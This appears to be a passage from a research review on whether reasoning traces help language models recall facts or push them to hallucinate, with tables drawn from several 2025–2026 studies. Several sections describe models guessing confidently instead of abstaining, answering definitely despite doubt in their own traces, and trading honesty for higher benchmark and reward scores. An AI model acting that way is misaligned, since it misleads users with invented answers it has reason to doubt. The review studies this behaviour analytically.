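Zhang and colleagues took 3,519 questions from ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a set built from a database of facts, and gave them to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. A typical question asks who was president in 2012 of the country that uses the Unidad de Valor Constante (Rafael Correa of Ecuador). The team kept the 3,434 traces that ended in a right answer and trained six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 32B, and two smaller SmolLM2 models to imitate them. They then tested the models on 23,900 questions from six sets, including SimpleQA and unseen CWQ questions, and used a language model to judge the answers.

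The averages below, calculated from their results for the Qwen2.5 models, weight each question set equally. Columns after the second show changes in points from the original instruction-tuned model.

| Size | Original accuracy | Asked to think step by step | Fine-tuned on traces | Fine-tuned, CWQ left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 10.8% | +4.0 | +4.6 | +4.4 |
| 1.5B | 22.0% | +1.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
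| 3B | 28.2% | +0.7 | +3.7 | +3.5 |
| 7B | 35.9% | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| 14B | 39.0% | +1.7 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| 32B | 41.8% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.7 |

The 0.5B model gained the most, but the gains do not fall smoothly with size. The 1.5B model barely improved, while the 3B model improved by almost four points. An earlier version of the paper, which used a different judge and had another question set in place of SimpleQA, shows a steadier decline with size: +5.9, +4.2, +3.4, −1.1, +0.7 and +0.3 points. On the five question sets that both versions share, the 1.5B model gained 4.3 points in the earlier version and 0.1 in the later one. Because the pattern changed this much between two versions of one study, it is weak evidence for a general rule about size.

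Not all of the gain comes from learning to reason. Asking the 0.5B model to think step by step, without fine-tuning, produced most of its improvement. That prompt also told the model to put its final answer in a box, which the plain prompt did not. When there was no box, Zhang and colleagues took the last ten tokens of the response as the answer. An instruction-tuned model could lose credit if it named the right person early in a sentence and then kept generating text, so some of the gain from prompting and fine-tuning may come from changes in answer format.

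At 32B, the small average gain comes entirely from CWQ, the source of the training questions. Accuracy on WebQSP, which includes simpler questions such as where Diego Velázquez died, fell by 5.8 points at 32B and by 6.3 at 7B.

These details remove much of the conflict with Yao and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues found the clearest gains at 0.5B and 3B, and Yao and colleagues tested no distilled model below 8B. Where the sizes overlap, Zhang and colleagues found changes close to zero, apart from two points at 14B, and losses on simple questions. The difference in sizes does not explain why R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 16 points on TriviaQA when Qwen2.5-7B lost nothing on average. The training data and baselines also differed. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a few thousand traces about facts, all with right answers. Yao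 and colleagues gave their base models three solved examples, and Zhang and colleagues gave theirs none. No one has varied the training data and the model size in the same experiment, so it is unclear how much each of these differences matters.

Zhang and colleagues made a second set of traces by showing the teacher models a chain of database facts linking each question to its answer. Training on these traces raised the 0.5B model's average by 6.1 points and the 32B model's by 0.2. The 32B model gained much more when it had 16 attempts at each question and needed only one right answer, but they did not run that test at other sizes.

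### Do less capable models gain more?

Gekhman and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that thinking helped less in models that were more accurate without it.

Their measure starts from pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. For each *k* from 1 to 100, they calculate how much thinking raises pass@k as a proportion of its value without thinking. They then take a weighted average:

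Ω = Σ *k* × (pass@k<sub>on</sub> − pass@k<sub>off</sub>) / pass@k<sub>off</sub> ÷ Σ *k*

Dividing the gain from thinking by a model's score with thinking off favors models that start low. For example, thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-answer accuracy by 11.2 points on EntityQuestions and 7.3 points on SimpleQA Verified, but the relative gain was larger on SimpleQA Verified (35% against 25%) because the model started lower there.

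Ω weights each term in proportion to *k*, so about three-quarters of it comes from cases where the model has more than 50 attempts. It measures which answers a model can reach at all, as Gekhman and colleagues intended, but is weak evidence about the single answer a user sees. The comparison also ranks the three models by capability rather than size, because Google has not published the sizes of its Gemini models. The result is therefore compatible with the TriviaQA trend in Qwen3 but adds little independent support for it.

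### Stored facts and recalled facts

Calderon and colleagues distinguished encoding failures from recall failures in Google's Gemma 3 family. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the text that originally surrounded it. An encoding failure is a fact the model has not stored and so cannot recall, however long it thinks. A recall failure is a fact the model has stored but cannot give in answer to questions, even with thinking.

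| Model | Encoding failures | Recall failures | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% |

As models grow from 1B to 27B parameters, encoding failures fall from 85% of facts to 23%, while recall failures rise and then level off at about a third of facts. Recall failures grow from 13% to 58% of the two kinds combined, so most of these failures in the largest model involve facts it has stored but fails to recall.

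Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models encode more facts but are not necessarily better at recalling them. However, recall also appears to improve with size in their results. The 1B model recalls only 6% of its encoded facts without thinking, and the proportion rises to 24%, 37% and 47% in the larger models. The total number of recall failures stays high because larger models also have many more encoded facts to recall.

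In larger models, thinking also recovers a larger share of the encoded facts that the model cannot recall directly, rising from about 4% at 1B to 21% at 27B. This resembles the rising recovery rate in Qwen3 and helps explain why the smallest Qwen3 model gained nothing on PopQA, since a model that has stored few of the answers has little to recover. But the comparison is loose, because Gemma 3 has no trained thinking mode and Calderon and colleagues instead prompted it to reason step by step. The table also leaves out facts that a model recalled directly but failed to recall with thinking. For the three larger Gemma models, step-by-step prompting made it more likely that at least one of eight answers was right but less likely that nearly all of them were.

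### Beyond 70 billion parameters

In Yao and colleagues' study, R1 and V3 are the only pair far above 70B. R1 does not continue the distilled series at a larger size, because DeepSeek trained it with both SFT and RL. Among models trained with both, the TriviaQA gains were 2.4 points at 9B, 2.7 and 4.0 at 32B, and 2.2 at 671B, so they show no trend with size.

V3 answered 76.8% of the TriviaQA questions without thinking, and R1 still improved on that. With Qwen3-32B's rates of recovery and overturning, thinking would stop helping once a model could answer about 72% of questions without it. The two rates therefore probably continue to improve with scale, although R1 and V3 differ in more than whether they think.

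The effect of size is inconsistent across the proprietary models that Calderon and colleagues tested. The figures below are the shares of facts each model recalled only with thinking. Developers do not publish the models' sizes, but the cheaper model in each pair is presumably the smaller one.

| Family | Cheaper model | More expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash, 19.2% | Pro, 13.0% |
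| Gemini 3 | Flash, 12.6% | Pro, 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | mini, 20.3% | GPT-5, 21.5% |

Gemini 2.5 was the only family in which the cheaper model benefited more from thinking. In Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA test, thinking added 21 points to GPT-5's accuracy and seven to GPT-5 mini's, the opposite of what the Qwen3 results on TriviaQA would suggest. Thinking still helped even the strongest models tested, in the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 generation, to recover facts. None of these studies includes the leading models of late 2026, such as Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra.

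## Does longer thinking make a model answer when it should abstain?

Turning thinking on can lower a model's hallucination rate, but making it think for longer can raise the rate again. GPT-5 gave fewer false answers on SimpleQA with a little thinking than with almost none, but with a lot of thinking it gave about as many as with almost none, mainly because it attempted more questions. Several other models also decline to answer less often when they think for longer, though some decline more often.

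Reasoning training may also make models less likely to abstain when they should, regardless of trace length. The evidence is fairly strong for small or distilled models, and much weaker for large commercial models.

### Fourteen models at different lengths of thinking

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on SimpleQA, FRAMES and 600 questions from FACTS Parametric, the recall test in Google's FACTS benchmark. FACTS questions resemble web searches, such as "highest hockey stadium in india". The team lengthened thinking in whichever way each model allowed:

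- OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini have an effort setting, which the team raised from low to high.
- Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a budget of thinking tokens. It ranged from 256 to 2,048 for Gemini and from 1,024 to 4,096 for Claude.
- Qwen3 and the R1-distilled models have neither control. When one of them tried to stop thinking, the team appended the word "Wait" so that it continued, up to 12 times.

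In its prompt, the team invited every model except GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to say "I don't know" when unsure, as it did when comparing thinking on and off.

Longer thinking mostly left accuracy unchanged. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points from nearly three times as much thinking. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, gained three to five points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, then nothing more at high effort.

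Hallucination rates changed much more. These are the largest changes on SimpleQA:

| Model | Change in thinking | Change in hallucination rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | low to high effort | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | low to high effort | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | low to high effort | +12 |
| GPT-5 | low to high effort | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | larger token budget | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | low to high effort | −4.4 |
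| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | "Wait" appended | more than −12 |

GPT-5 mini's average trace grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens over this range, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's grew from 530 to 1,580. The remaining models showed no consistent trend.

For the two GPT-5 models, these changes partly undo the benefit of turning thinking on. The high-effort figures below are the low-effort rates plus the reported increases.

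| Model | Minimal effort | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.5% | 14.9% | about 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.4% | 40.6% | over 55% |

GPT-5 is still far better at high effort than at minimal effort because it answers about twice as many questions correctly. But from low to high effort, its hallucination rate rose by nine points while its F-score stayed near 52%, which implies that accuracy rose by only one to three points.

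The increase also depends on the model abstaining on some questions to begin with. When Zhao and colleagues stopped inviting models to say "I don't know", o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave false answers to more than 70% of SimpleQA questions. Longer thinking did not consistently lower the rate of false answers for any model they tested.

In a test of GPT-5 mini, longer thinking increased hallucination only when the model had to answer from memory. The model answered 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with several conditions each. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, the model wrote nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens with no gain in accuracy, and its hallucination rate rose by more than ten percentage points.

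### Where the extra false answers come from

To find the source of these changes, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same question at two lengths of thinking. They selected questions where the model gave a false answer at only one length, then checked whether its other response was correct or an abstention.

For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new false answers at high effort came from questions that it had declined at low effort. The other 5% replaced correct answers. On FACTS Parametric and FRAMES, more than 85% came from declined questions. When longer thinking eliminated a false answer, the model usually declined the question instead. Grok-3 mini declined in 93.1% of these cases and answered correctly in the rest, while R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined in 88.8%.

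These percentages are less decisive than they seem, because most of the responses that could turn into false answers were abstentions to begin with. For example, Qwen3-8B with thinking on answered 3.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly and declined 66.7%. If new false answers replaced those responses at random, 95% would still replace abstentions. Zhao and colleagues do not compare their percentages with such a baseline.

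Their conclusion still holds, because if accuracy stays flat and false answers rise by 25 points, abstentions must fall by about 25 points. But we cannot tell from the data whether answering was a mistake in each case, since some of the new answers were correct.

Gemini 2.5 is a special case because its smallest thinking budgets often cut off the reasoning trace before it was complete. When asked for the size of a bail bond set in 2006, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran out of its 256 tokens while still planning how to recall the figure, and declined to answer. With 512 tokens, it finished the trace and answered $2 million, but the correct figure was $3,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy and hallucination rate both rose with the budget because more traces reached an answer, right or wrong.

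Gemini 2.5 Pro more often answered even when its trace was incomplete, so a larger token budget helped it on FRAMES. One question asked who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the trace ended after the model had worked out the new birth year, and it answered "Harold Macmillan". With 512 tokens, it got as far as the year 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. Of the false answers that disappeared when the budget doubled in this way, 71.5% became correct answers rather than abstentions. Unlike the bail bond question, FRAMES questions need several steps, so completing them can correct an answer.

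### Reasoning models on unanswerable questions

All 14 of those models had already had reasoning training, so the experiment cannot show whether that training changed how readily they decline. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested this more directly in *AbstentionBench*, using more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, such as when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, or omit essential information, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks for a drug dose.

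A second model judged whether each response abstained. Saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, and pointing out a false premise all counted as abstaining. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained. The accuracy figures below come from the benchmark's answerable questions.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
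| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → s1.1-32B | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 75% → 80% | 69% → 66% |
| Tülu 3 70B, before → after its RL stage | 79% → 79% | 67% → 66% |
| Tülu 3 8B, before → after its RL stage | 74% → 75% | 53% → 51% |

The widely quoted claim that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24% comes from the first two rows, where abstention fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, an average of 24. Both reasoning models became more accurate and abstained much less often, even on mathematics problems with missing information.

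However, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1 learned to reason by imitating other models' reasoning traces, not through RL. In the Tülu 3 models, where the benchmark does isolate an RL stage, recall fell by only one or two points. Kirichenko and colleagues interpret this as evidence that RL with checkable rewards harms abstention, but their judge's labels differed from human labels on 12% of responses, so such a small change is weak evidence. The commercial model o1, which did learn through large-scale RL, abstained nearly as often as GPT-4o, although the two are not a matched pair.

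The test procedure may also account for some of the loss in the distilled models. The team ended the thinking phase by inserting the words "Final Answer:" before the model's reply. This cue, which the instruction-tuned models did not get, could discourage a reply like "I can't tell without knowing the weight". It probably does not explain all of a 20-point gap, but nobody has measured its effect.

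The reasoning traces often contained expressions of doubt, even though the final answers were definite. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge found more uncertainty when it read the trace as well as the answer. Whether a model can tell that a question is unanswerable is thus separate from whether it abstains. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the models' internal activity, which differs between solvable and unsolvable problems even when the model goes on to answer both.

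Longer thinking affected abstention less consistently on these datasets than on SimpleQA. As s1.1's thinking budget grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, while its abstention recall stayed the same or fell, depending on the dataset. For o1, abstention recall on science questions with missing context was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On two mathematics datasets, it changed by three points or less.

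Most of AbstentionBench is only indirectly relevant to closed-book recall. No one can answer a dosage question that omits the weight, so a model needs to detect that the question is incomplete. SimpleQA questions do have answers, and abstaining correctly on them requires a model to detect gaps in its own memory.

### The "hallucination tax"

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) provides the best evidence that RL itself can stop models from abstaining. The study used RL to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, two of them instruction-tuned, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

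After training, the models rarely declined to answer. On mathematics word problems with no solution, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. On SelfAware, a set of 1,032 unanswerable factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?", the four trained models refused 1%, 9%, 16% and 1% of the time. The training data contained no questions of this kind, so the habit of answering seems to have carried over from mathematics to factual questions.

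The fall was large in relative terms, but refusal rates had little room to fall, since the models' averages started between zero and about 20%. Shi and colleagues counted a refusal only if the model put the exact words "I don't know." in its answer box, so a sensible reply that nobody has found any aliens would not count.

Their training prompts may have made the effect unusually strong. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but on ordinary problems that reply never received a reward. The model therefore had many chances to try abstaining and learn not to. Without the instruction, a model would seldom answer a mathematics problem with "I don't know", so RL would have fewer abstentions to discourage. This could be one reason why the RL stage reduced the Tülu 3 models' abstention so little, although the two studies also differ in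 their data and in how they count abstentions.

Another result suggests that the reward is responsible, rather than RL in general. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded only refusals on those, refusal rates rose far above their original level in three of the four models.

### Asking about things that do not exist

A newer benchmark, *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), comes closer to testing what a model does at the limits of its knowledge. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names to make 62,411 plausible terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", keeping only those that never appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any description of one is false, so the judge needs no reference answer and only checks whether the model abstained.

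Questions about invented concepts seem to predict how models behave on real facts, unlike many other unanswerable questions. Across models and question types, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those on rare real concepts, but at only 0.31 with those on common ones.

The table gives hallucination rates on 1,060 invented terms for four kinds of question: whether the term exists, what it means, when it originated, and where it originated. For the reasoning models, the rates cover only responses that reached a final answer.

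| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |

These figures do not establish Jung and Gonen's conclusion that reasoning models hallucinate more than others. Gemma 3 12B, which has no trained thinking mode, has the highest hallucination rates. Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model with reasoning training, has some of the lowest, though it also abstains more than most models on things that do exist. The benchmark does not compare either dedicated reasoning model with the model it was trained from.

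The differences between columns are more informative. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b accepted only 4% of the invented terms as real when asked directly whether they existed. When asked where the same terms originated, it named a place 73% of the time. The model could often recognize that a term was invented, but it seldom checked when the question assumed the term was real.

The benchmark gives only weak evidence against the finding that gpt-oss-20b hallucinates more when it thinks for longer. The model's measured hallucination rate was lower at medium effort than at low effort for every kind of question and for invented names, but many medium-effort responses hit the token limit before reaching an answer. For the place questions in the table, only 24.5% finished. The true medium-effort rate for those questions could be anywhere from 11%, if all the unfinished responses would have ended in abstentions,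 to 86%, if all would have ended in false answers. That range includes the low-effort rate of 73%.

If every unfinished response is counted as a false answer, the decrease remains only for questions about what a term means. For these questions, 80.5% of responses finished, and the worst-case rate is 52.5%, slightly below the low-effort rate. So moderately longer thinking did not make gpt-oss-20b answer more on at least this kind of question. At high effort, where Zhao and colleagues saw the 25-point increase, so few responses finished that Jung and Gonen report no rates.

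### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a general explanation, which does not depend on reasoning, for why models answer when they should abstain. In their first example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model, three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

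They trace such errors to pretraining, by comparing two tasks. One is to write a valid statement. The other is to judge whether a given statement is valid, in a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors. Any base model can serve as such a judge if it accepts the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − |V| / |E| − δ

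where |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that is normally small after pretraining. If the training data never mentioned someone's birthday, the model cannot tell the right date from the others, and its misjudgment rate approaches one half. There are also 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V| / |E| is tiny. The lower bound is then close to 100%. A related result concerns facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays do, a base model should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays.

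A model that always says "I don't know" escapes the bound, but it is useless as a model of text. Abstention on the right questions therefore has to come from later training, and there the grading matters. Suppose that a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, then

expected score of guessing = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

score of "I don't know" = 0

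If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever *p*, the chance of guessing correctly, is above zero. This holds even for a birthday picked at random. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. A model that abstains on those 40 questions scores 60, while one that always guesses scores 64 on average and ranks higher on a leaderboard, despite giving an average of 36 wrong answers.

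If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, a guess has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), so guessing raises the expected score only when *p* exceeds *k* / (1 + *k*). With *k* = 1, as in AA-Omniscience's main score, the threshold is 50%. The cautious model still scores 60, but the guessing model falls to 28. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialized hallucination tests with such penalties will not change much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

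### Does the argument apply more strongly to reasoning models?

Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis covers reasoning models too, but they do not claim that it applies more strongly to them. There is good reason to suspect that it does, because many reasoning models are trained with a right-or-wrong score as the reward. Benchmark scores influence instruction-tuned models mainly through developers, who choose data and methods that raise the scores. The reward in training these models usually comes from human preferences, and a person can prefer an honest "I don't know" to an invented date.

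Under DeepSeek's formula for R1-Zero, training discourages an abstention exactly as much as a wrong answer to the same problem. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem, of which two are right, 13 are wrong and one is "I don't know". Subtracting the mean reward of 0.125 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.33 gives each right answer an advantage of +2.65, and each wrong answer and the abstention an advantage of −0.38. If none of the 16 is right, every reward is the same, and the problem neither encourages nor discourages abstaining. Training therefore discourages abstaining only through problems that the model can sometimes solve.

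The experiments support this only in part. RL with such a reward almost eliminated refusals in the small models that Shi and colleagues trained, including those on factual questions, but it barely affected Tülu 3. The largest losses in AbstentionBench occurred in models that had no RL during their reasoning training, so imitation must also be able to make models answer when they should abstain. That is plausible if the traces they imitate nearly always end in an answer. Zhang and colleagues, for example, kept only traces that ended in a right answer, so the student model had no abstentions to copy. Later stages of training can also restore caution. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, gives no full answer to more than a third of AA-Omniscience questions.

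Rewards alone cannot explain why the same model guesses more at high effort than at low effort, since its weights are the same in both cases. Zhao and colleagues present their results as support for the argument about guessing, and a model trained to guess might well need only a candidate answer to do so. But the longer trace must still supply that candidate or make it look more certain. Zhao and colleagues suspect a form of confirmation bias, in which the trace adds invented support to an early guess.

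## Why can thinking recover a fact that needs no derivation?

Models correctly name the city where an artist was born more often when they think first, even though the city can't be derived from the artist's name. The best-supported explanation is that a model has stored many of the facts it gets wrong, and that writing a reasoning trace helps it recall them. The trace seems to help by giving the model more computation before it answers, and it can also bring up related facts that make the right answer more likely. Studies of many models have found evidence that they store facts they fail to recall, but the direct tests of how a trace helps used only one model.

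### Separating storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on WikiProfile, a benchmark they built from Wikipedia. One of its 2,150 facts is about the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed with bassist Bobby Paterson.

The team tested whether a model had encoded this fact by giving it the opening of the Wikipedia article, stopping just before "Bobby Paterson", and asking it to continue. A model trained as an assistant might continue sensibly without naming anyone, so a second test used the same passage but ended with a question about the bassist's name. The team switched thinking off for both tests to make it harder for a model to pass by working out the answer.

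To find out whether the model *knew* the fact, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two were direct and asked for the bassist. Two were reversed and asked which band Paterson had formed with the others. Each pair had one wording close to Wikipedia's and one more conversational. The team graded each question on its eight sampled responses:

*g* = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A fact counts as encoded if *g* exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tests, and as known if *g* exceeds 0.5 on all four questions. The grade ignores abstentions and partly correct answers, so these results measure recall and provide little evidence about hallucination rates.

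GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, so they had stored most of the facts they failed to recall without thinking. The table covers the seven models trained to think. Its last three columns are calculated from rounded figures, so the final column is approximate.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded but not known without thinking | Share of these recovered by thinking | Share of unencoded facts recovered |
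|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 25.8% | 58% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 24.0% | 53% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5% | 31.1% | 42% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1% | 46.1% | 42% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 35.5% | 50% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 33.7% | 64% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8% | 39.3% | 52% | 19% |

Thinking recovered roughly 40–65% of the encoded facts that a model could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the unencoded ones. The rate for unencoded facts is based on only about 40 facts for Gemini 3 Pro, but the gap is still large for GPT-5 mini, which had about 360 unencoded facts. The recovery rates are probably a little too high, because some facts close to the 0.5 threshold would cross it on a second run even without thinking.

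Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **More varied answers.** If thinking only made answers more random, a right one would turn up more often among eight samples, but the model would not give it consistently. Models trained to think became more consistent, which rules this out as the main cause.
- **Derivation from other facts.** Asked where Oasis played their first gig, a model might recall that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk club there put on new bands. This can work even if the model never stored the answer.
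- **Easier recall.** The trace helps the model reach the stored answer itself, so only encoded facts should benefit.

The contrast between encoded and unencoded facts best fits the explanation that thinking makes recall easier. Derivation is still possible, since a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to derive it, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. They favor recall partly because each question is about a single fact and needs no complex deduction.

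### Rare facts and reversed questions

Thinking raised recall most for facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and for reversed questions. The table includes only encoded facts. "Popular" and "rare" mean the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of pages, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model and type of fact or question | Recalled without thinking | Gain from thinking (points) | Share of failures recovered |
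|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular | 84.6% | 11.3 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare | 63.3% | 20.1 | 55% |
| GPT-5, direct | 82.9% | 12 | 70% |
| GPT-5, reversed | 74% | 19 | 73% |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, so the large difference in recall has little to do with storage. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. The gain in percentage points is largest there, mainly because there were more failures to recover, but thinking recovered a smaller share of the failures on rare facts than on popular ones.

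The definition of "known" is strict because it requires recall in both directions. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts in one direction and 74% in the other, but only about 65% in both. A user could therefore have obtained many of the facts counted as "recall failures" by asking the question the other way round. Rewording a question in the same direction made no significant difference in any model.

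A model that has learned "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B, a difficulty researchers call the reversal curse. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. The models could recognize answers they could not produce, which is evidence against the interpretation that a model stores the link in only one direction.

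A model may recognize the right answer among several options without having stored it, because it can sometimes infer which option fits. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, measured this with four-option questions that give a definition and ask for the word. They replaced the right word with a wrong one that roughly fitted the definition. Models chose the substitute 28–41% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the right word was available, they chose it 48–61 percentage points more often than the substitute. Inference explains some of the recognition but probably not most of it.

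Thinking may help a model answer reversed questions by letting it recall facts in the direction it learned them. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes traces in which a model proposes a name, recalls the description that goes with it, and stops if the description matches the question. To answer "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?", a model could think of Manchester bands and recall where each one played its first gig. A model trained to reason this way improved on a set of purely reversed facts, but it still did worse than a model that had the source documents in its prompt.

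### Small hints and stored answers

The WikiProfile team inferred that facts were "encoded" from how models behaved, without locating them in the models' parameters. WikiProfile's passages have a median length of 100 words, and some of those words may help a model guess the answer, although the team tried to exclude guessable facts. Two later studies therefore tested much smaller hints.

Xia and colleagues gave six open-weight models definitions of 2,406 English and Chinese words. If a model failed to name a word in 21 attempts, they gave it the first letter or Chinese character. Given the definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times. With the first letter, *u*, it answered correctly in all 20 further attempts. Another 20 attempts without the letter produced no correct answers. Across the models, the hint raised the success rate by 50 percentage points in English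 and 30 in Chinese, compared with trying again without it. Models did worse with a wrong letter than with no letter. But a first letter also narrows the choice, and Xia and colleagues say they cannot fully separate retrieving a word from searching for one that fits both the letter and the definition.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models a similar hint on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and a third question set by starting each response with the first token of the right answer and letting the model continue. In 16 instruction-tuned models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers were longer than one token.

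This hint can also give the answer away, since a model that knows only that an Olympic host city starts with "P" might guess Paris. To check, the team compared the right first token with a wrong one that could start the same type of answer and that the model considered about equally likely. They used only questions where the right first token was not among the model's leading candidates. If the token were only a hint, the model should continue with equal confidence after either one. Four models were more confident after the right token on 60–67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models therefore had some information about the right answer beyond what the hint gave them, but the effect is modest.

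Prompted reasoning corrected many of the same errors without any hint. In 16 attempts at step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the first-token hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B version, the figures were 62% and 47%. Sok and colleagues conclude that many errors occur at the first token of the answer, where the model commits to a wrong start. Thinking may help partly because it delays that commitment.

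### A hundred attempts at each question

Gekhman and colleagues asked whether thinking reaches new answers or merely makes likely ones more likely. To find out, they used their 100 samples per question in each mode from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are right, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

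where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. If two of 100 answers are right, for instance, pass@1 is 2% and pass@50 is about 75%.

Thinking's advantage in pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, persisted up to 100 attempts in every model and on both question sets, and it often widened. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@*k* at some values of *k*. If thinking only promoted answers that were already fairly likely, its advantage should have shrunk as *k* grew, because the non-thinking mode would eventually have produced the same answers.

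Gekhman and colleagues describe the additional answers as "effectively unreachable" when the model doesn't think, meaning that it is very unlikely to produce them but still could. Even an answer with a 1% chance per attempt fails to appear in 100 attempts about 37% of the time.

Yang and colleagues used RL on factual questions to train models to answer without reasoning. After training, the models often did as well in one or two attempts as they had in 16 or 32 before. But this advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. RL had mostly increased how often the models gave correct answers that they had previously given only rarely, since the original models could usually reach the same answers within 256 attempts.

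A high pass@*k* helps a user only if the model can pick out the right answer from its *k* attempts, and often it cannot. When Sok and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B begin its answer with each of 36 different characters, at least one answer was correct for two-thirds of the questions. Letting the model choose by its own confidence improved accuracy only a little, because it was usually more confident in its original wrong start.

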